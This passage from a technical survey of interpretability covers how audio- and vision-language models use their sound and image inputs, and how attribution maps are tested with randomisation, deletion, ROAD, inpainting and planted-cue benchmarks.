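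For example, suppose a model recognises 20% of questions from the transcript, 40% from the recording and 80% when a note identifies the intonation. The recording gives (40 − 20)/(80 − 20), or a third, of the improvement that the note gives. If step 2 shows a clear internal signal for the intonation, the model represents it but underuses it.

Peng and Nuchged found this pattern in seven of eleven combinations of model and speech collection. When distinguishing questions from statements, three models achieved 30% to 36% of the possible improvement, and the fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, achieved none. Its activations separated the two kinds of recording perfectly, yet it answered "statement" every time unless a written note gave the intonation. Of the other four combinations, three had a weak internal signal, and in one the model used the recording almost as well as the written note.

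The changes to activations moved the scores in the predicted direction in all 18 tests. In one test with Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry recordings that the model recognised rose from 37% to 100%. However, strong changes also caused some recordings without the target emotion to be counted as having it, so they biased the model towards one answer rather than only restoring its use of the sound. The tests show that the signal can affect the answer, but not how much it does in normal use. The written note is also an imperfect standard, because a model may respond more readily to an explicit description than to any sound.

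Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear*, found evidence that part of the problem lies earlier, in the encoder. They used a benchmark in which the voice and the words conflict, as when a cheerful voice says something that implies sadness. Three open models answered according to the voice 8% to 21% of the time and the words 64% to 77% of the time. Amplifying selected units in the encoder raised average accuracy by 10 to 26 points, but amplifying units in the language model by a similar rule raised it by less than half a point.

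Peng and Nuchged also studied two of these models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. The results are compatible, because Peng and Nuchged pushed activations towards a known answer, whereas Huang and colleagues amplified units without knowing the answer. A cue can get through the encoder and still be too weak to outweigh the words. The encoder method also reduced Kimi-Audio's accuracy on emotion from 83.5% to 18%.

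*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) examines when information about an object's position in a picture reaches a model's answer. The researchers repeated their changes to activations with a blank image, which is a useful control. In two models, the effect fell from 0.156 and 0.168 to within 0.04 of zero, so the information they had changed came from the picture, not the wording of the question.

### Attention heads that signal listening

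A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights for drawing on other positions. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) studied two models with 1,024 heads each. They calculated the share of each head's attention that fell on audio tokens and correlated it with whether the model answered practice questions correctly. They then combined the 20 heads with the strongest correlations, positive or negative, into a "listening" score.

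The score predicted correctness on new questions better than scores from random heads did. It was also higher for questions where replacing the recording with silence changed the model's answer. The second result is better evidence that the model uses the recording, since differences in question difficulty could also make attention correlate with correctness.

Glazer and colleagues then used the heads to strengthen the effect of the audio. They ran the model once with the recording and once with silence, took the difference between the activations in the layers containing the selected heads, and added a multiple of it to the final activations. On 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds, accuracy rose from 49.20% to 57.25% for Qwen2-Audio and from 64.50% to 69.40% for R1-AQA. When they used random heads to choose the layers, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The models had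 evidently underused useful information in the audio, although the difference in activations also includes their reaction to silence.

### An image can matter for the wrong reason

A model can depend heavily on an image without using the relevant part of it. Lan, Walter and colleagues tested this in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) with questions about whether a picture contains a given object. The accuracy of seven open models fell to near chance without any image. The researchers then used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so the correct answer was always "no", but six models still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of the pictures.

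The rest of the scene probably supported these answers, just as a baseball field suggests a glove. Blacking out only the object had a smaller effect than blacking out the whole box around it, which also hid its outline and immediate surroundings. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of "yes" answers fell from 99% to 94% with the object covered and to 84% with the box covered.

Finding which part of the input mattered requires measuring smaller units. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), for example, calculates Shapley values for video frames and pieces of text. Measuring the whole modality first is still useful, because an attribution map of the image will highlight something even when the image hardly affects the answer.

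### A model's own account of its evidence

Many multimodal models explain their answers in words, for instance by writing that a glove is visible on the player's left hand. None of these tests shows whether such an explanation correctly identifies what influenced the answer. The baseball field in the image may have influenced it even though the explanation mentions only the glove.

Models can also describe images they never received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) calls an answer a "mirage" if it appears to rest on an image when there is none. Such an answer is easy to recognise if the analyst has withheld the image. When the model has an image, a mirage can't be identified from its output alone, so the researchers infer one by comparing the model's responses with and without the image.

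Reports about sound are open to the same doubt. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, found units that respond to a property such as happiness in both recordings and written descriptions. They shifted these units in a direction calculated from text alone. Qwen2.5-Omni then answered "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% of them before the shift and at most 45% when they shifted random units instead. A model can therefore report a happy voice because of its internal state, even when the recording contains no voice. To test such a report, an analyst has to change the feature the model mentions and see whether its answer changes.

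## Testing whether an explanation is right

An attribution map needs testing as much as a model's written account of its evidence does. Different methods often highlight different parts of the same picture, and a map can look sensible even when it has little to do with the network. A reviewer can start with a quick check that identifies maps unrelated to what the network learned, then test whether the highlighted units influence the output.

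### Scramble the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a simple test of whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map after each step. If the map depends on the learned weights, it should change substantially. In a second version, they trained a new network on data with shuffled labels. That network could only memorise the labels, so its maps should differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

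Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel, both passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. An edge detector applied to a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, and that outline can easily be mistaken for an explanation.

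The result of a randomisation test depends on how the reviewer compares the maps from before and after. With Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after several layers had been randomised, and the correlation between the old and new rankings stayed high when plus and minus signs were ignored. With the signs included, it fell to zero almost at once. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, where 1 means the same pattern, but the two maps shared only 10.9% of their top-ranked patches, about what chance would produce. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they show, so it makes sense to report the overlap of the top-ranked units as well.

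Some methods fail the check only partly. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 pictures from four apple classes. It compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture. When only the final classifying layer was randomised, the SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. When the whole network was randomised, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.18. The paper concludes that much of the SmoothGrad map comes from the image's low-level structure, and therefore treats SmoothGrad's higher rate of pointing at diseased spots with caution.

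A useless map can pass easily. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined a common similarity measure that contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C).

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor tiny, so noise gets close to the best possible result.

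A good map can also do badly on this check. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, however random the later layers are. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after those later layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer may barely change their class scores. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and tracked the output, Guided Backpropagation, which fails the check, clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. They warn against choosing or rejecting a method on this check alone.

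The result of a randomisation check on one network may not hold for another. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that randomisation changed the maps more for ResNet-101 than for the smaller ResNet-18 with every method except Grad-CAM. A reviewer should run the check on the network in question and record how much both its outputs and the maps changed.

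### Delete the top-ranked units

A map that passes may still rank the units wrongly. In a deletion test, the reviewer removes units from most to least important and records the class score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so the area under the score curve is small. An insertion test starts with every unit removed and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Kasmi and colleagues extended both tests to wavelet coefficients, so they can be used on sound as well as images.

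In an invented example, a photograph has three regions (a dog's head, its legs and the sky), and the network gives "dog" a score of 0.9. One method blacks out each region in turn. The network reacts strongly to a black sky, so the score falls most for that region, and the method ranks the regions sky, head, legs. A second method blurs each region instead and ranks them head, legs, sky. The table shows the deletion curve for each ranking with each fill (black or blurred).

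| Fill in the test | Ranking | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Sky, head, legs | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Black | Head, legs, sky | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Blur | Sky, head, legs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Blur | Head, legs, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 |

The area in the first row is the average of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, which are the averages of each pair of neighbouring scores.

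Each ranking scores best when the test uses the fill that produced it. This makes the test circular, because a method scores better for using the same fill as the reviewer, and any missingness bias in that fill counts as evidence for the map. For this reason, García-Peguinho and colleagues avoided such tests in their study of audio fills. They also cite work in which changing a test's settings could produce any desired ranking of methods.

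At a minimum, the area should be clearly smaller than for random orderings of the same units, and this should hold with a fill that the explanation method did not use. Some methods produce a mask that marks each unit as either in or out. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) shows that larger masks of this kind get better insertion scores, but not better deletion scores. A comparison of such masks by insertion should therefore also give their sizes.

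### Retrain the network or repaint the picture

Covered pictures differ from the network's training data, and its score may fall for that reason alone. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. Researchers compute an importance map for every picture in the dataset, replace the top-ranked pixels with a fixed colour, train a new network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy. They then repeat the procedure with more pixels removed. Because the new network was trained on pictures containing the fill colour, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held useful information.

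A network retrained on images with the marked pixels removed can learn the answer from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* with a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a blank patch on the correct side. The retrained network can use the patch to find the answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a low score.

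The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, which showed where pixels had been removed but none of the picture content. On a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Their own test, ROAD, uses a fill that is harder to spot. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four beside, above or below it and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

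To test whether its new way of filling in removed pixels made rankings more consistent, the ROAD study ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0 when removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, and about 0.6 with the new fill. Retraining also made little difference with the new fill, since the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. *H-Sets* (2026) chose ROAD over the older tests because plain deletion creates artefacts and ROAR takes a lot of computation.

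A correlation of 0.6 still leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Averaging neighbours also fills a large hole with a smooth smear, which may itself be unlike the images the network was trained on. ROAR has a further problem that a better fill can't solve. If the original network recognised dogs by their ears, a network retrained on images with the ears removed can use the tails instead. Its accuracy then stays high, even though the map was right about the original network.

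Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use an image generator for the fill:

1. They find the classifier's second choice for a picture, such as "wolf" for a picture it calls "husky".
2. They erase the highest-scoring patches, from 10% to 50% of the picture, and have the generator Stable Diffusion fill the gap from a prompt that names the second choice.
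3. The map earns credit only if the classifier's answer changes to that second choice. A change to some unrelated class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", counts for nothing.
4. They reduce the credit if a new map for the second choice highlights areas that the generator did not repaint and that had not supported that choice before.

They then checked how far each test separated real explanation methods from random maps. The table shows the average distance between the two, scaled so that the best and worst methods are 1 apart.

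| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

For a vision transformer, the new inpainting test did about as well as blurring or using the average colour. On the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad scored best in the older tests, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, scored best with inpainting. SmoothGrad's maps consist of scattered dots, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that covering scattered dots confuses a network whatever the dots show.

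The inpainting test may have the opposite bias. A generator can paint a wolf into one large gap more easily than into many small ones, so compact maps may score well even if the network used something else. Step 4 also relies on maps from the method under test, so some of the circularity returns. The test covers only the classifier's top answer and only second choices that the generator can draw recognisably, which for ResNet-50 meant 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

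### Plant a cue and look for it

None of these tests compares an explanation with a known correct answer. A reviewer can create such an answer by training a network to rely on a known cue, then check whether the explanation identifies that cue. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) did this for sound in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*. They added a cough at a random moment to every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. Training on the altered recordings raised the network's AUC (the probability that a random happy recording gets a higher score than a random other one) from 0.761 to 0.943, so the network had evidently learned to use the coughs.

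They then explained its answers by silencing random sets of 100-millisecond segments and fitting a simpler model to the results. These explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, which here is the probability that a segment with the cough ranked above one without it. The explanations would have revealed the fault to anyone who did not know about the coughs.

The benchmark also includes tasks in which people or software marked when the relevant sound occurs. In one, a network detects the word "little" in read speech, and all six versions of the explanation method located the word almost perfectly. In the others, networks count kick drums or detect dogs, music or speech. Random forests, collections of decision trees that can represent combinations of segments, did better than LIME's formula or SHAP on every task. Noise was the better fill for the drums, while silence was better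 for the dogs, music and speech.

Bolaños and colleagues also compared this answer key with a deletion-style score, which measures how much the network's output falls when the top-ranked segments are masked. For the drums, SHAP came first on the deletion score but last against the answer key. This is some of the clearest evidence that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

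The marked times are an imperfect standard because a network may use only part of a sound. A drum hit has most of its energy at the start, so an explanation that ignores the fading end gets an unfairly low score. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each hit, the best method's AUC rose to nearly 1, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. They left out recordings that the network had misclassified, since the marked sound may not explain a mistake. The coughs are also fairly easy to find because they are brief and separate from other sounds. A method that finds them could still miss a cue spread through the whole recording, such as a microphone's hum.

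Kim and colleagues applied the same principle to images when they used captioned photographs to test TCAV. Many newer studies instead check whether a map highlights the labelled object, without knowing whether the network relied on that object. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports such scores for ImageNet. On the transformer ViT-L/16, the highest point of the map fell on the object in 83% of pictures with the LIMA method and 49% with Grad-ECLIP. On the smaller ViT-B/16, the figures were 82% and 87%.

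Such scores also depend on the network. In the same paper, retraining ViT-B/16 to rely on consistent evidence when a picture is shifted or rotated raised LIMA's score from 82% to 89%, with no change to LIMA. To avoid this ambiguity, the reviewer could plant a cue by pasting a small symbol into all the training pictures of one class, confirm that moving the symbol changes the network's answers, and then require the method to rank the symbol first. A method that passes can find that kind of cue, but the original network may rely on something harder to detect.

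### Repeat with other choices

The next test is to produce the explanation again with a different unit, fill and random seed, and check whether the conclusion stays the same. Pihlgren and Främling found that the choice of regions can matter more than the scoring formula, and Sarpong and Commey trace many attribution failures to choices that a report doesn't state.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that covering a car's wheel lowers the score by 0.42 with a grey fill, 0.38 with a blur and 0.05 with inpainting. An average of 0.28 would hide the disagreement. The report should give all three numbers and look for the reason they differ. For example, the inpainting model may have painted the wheel back in. Variation between random seeds should be treated separately because, unlike variation between fills, it shrinks as the analyst runs more tests.

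There is no standard threshold for passing, but a sensible one is that the claim in the report, such as "the wheel matters more than the background", should hold for every reasonable combination of choices. Such agreement doesn't prove that the claim is right, since an edge detector also produces the same map every time. Stability under these choices also doesn't protect against tampering. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) show in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* that attribution maps can change greatly while a network's prediction stays the same.

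Claims about a task, rather than one network, also need to hold when someone retrains the network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this requirement limits how inputs can be ranked. Suppose two inputs carry nearly the same information, and two equally accurate networks each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking puts the first input on top for one network and the second on top for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. No ranking that orders the two inputs can therefore be both faithful and stable. Averaging the scores over many networks gives a stable result, but the two inputs tie. An auditor examining a single deployed network doesn't face this problem, because only that network's behaviour matters.

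### Ask people to predict the network

An explanation can be correct but still useless to its readers. To test whether explanations are useful, a researcher shows people some pictures with the network's answers and explanations of those answers, then asks them to predict the network's answers to new pictures. If the explanations are useful, these people should predict more accurately than people who saw no explanations.

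If a network is 90% accurate, people can predict its answer 90% of the time by naming the object themselves, so the new pictures should include many of the network's mistakes. A third group should see maps taken from other pictures, for the same reason that Xu used placebo edits. If people predicted 60% of the answers without maps, 68% with real maps and 67% with mismatched ones, nearly all of the improvement would come from something other than the maps' content, such as paying closer attention.

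Many studies instead measure which explanation people prefer. Cohen and colleagues showed 22 people pairs of maps, one that scored better on their inpainting test and one that scored better on an older test, and asked which better fitted the picture and the network's answer. Across 656 responses, people overwhelmingly chose the map that did better on the inpainting test. Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence that a map can be both faithful and convincing, although the participants never had to predict anything.

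In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, people's answers were nearly random. This result is a stronger warning than any preference study because the experiment measured whether people drew the right conclusion from the maps.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Some questions are beyond a whole family of methods, however well they do on these tests. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

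- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output for the baseline.
- It is linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

A drawback of completeness is that it ties each score to the baseline, which may be far from the input that needs explaining. Suppose a model's only input is the brightness of one pixel, which is 0.5, and the baseline is 0, or black. The pixel's score then has to be the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0.

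| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | Score | Effect of brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Output rises |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Output falls |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No change |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | Output rises |

Models A, B and C have the same score but each respond differently to brightening. Models A and D behave identically near the actual brightness but have different scores.

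The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value, that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and that the model could be any of a rich class of functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, because they can combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Now suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output depends on a pixel. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting a real dependence, and specificity the chance of correctly reporting none, each for the least favourable model. Then

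specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the score can guarantee better results than guessing. The result also holds for groups of inputs, so using regions instead of pixels does not avoid the problem. Without knowing more about the model, an analyst cannot conclude from a positive score that increasing the input would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the model ignores the input.

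A worst-case guarantee is weak evidence about typical networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict how the output would respond to changes in one input. On the three image datasets, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient all did about as well as guessing. The theorem does not cover the last three methods, which did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets. The image experiments changed single pixels, whose effects are tiny, so these experiments are weaker evidence about regions.

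The theorem does not apply to several narrower questions. If the model is a weighted sum, the scores describe its behaviour exactly. The gradient correctly gives the effect of a small enough change. Shapley values also still correctly share out the difference between this output and the baseline's, according to their own definition.

For anything else, the reliable approach is to state the question precisely and run the model on the altered inputs. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5% of its range can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input does, n random tests will detect such an effect with a probability of at least

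1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the 1% threshold, δ is the 5% range and L, here 1, is the limit on how fast the output can change. Five tests give 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and they never raise a false alarm. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 for a probability of over 90%. Fading the whole watermark in and out as one unit makes it a question about a single input again, although this could miss a network that responds only to an unusual combination of the ten pixels.
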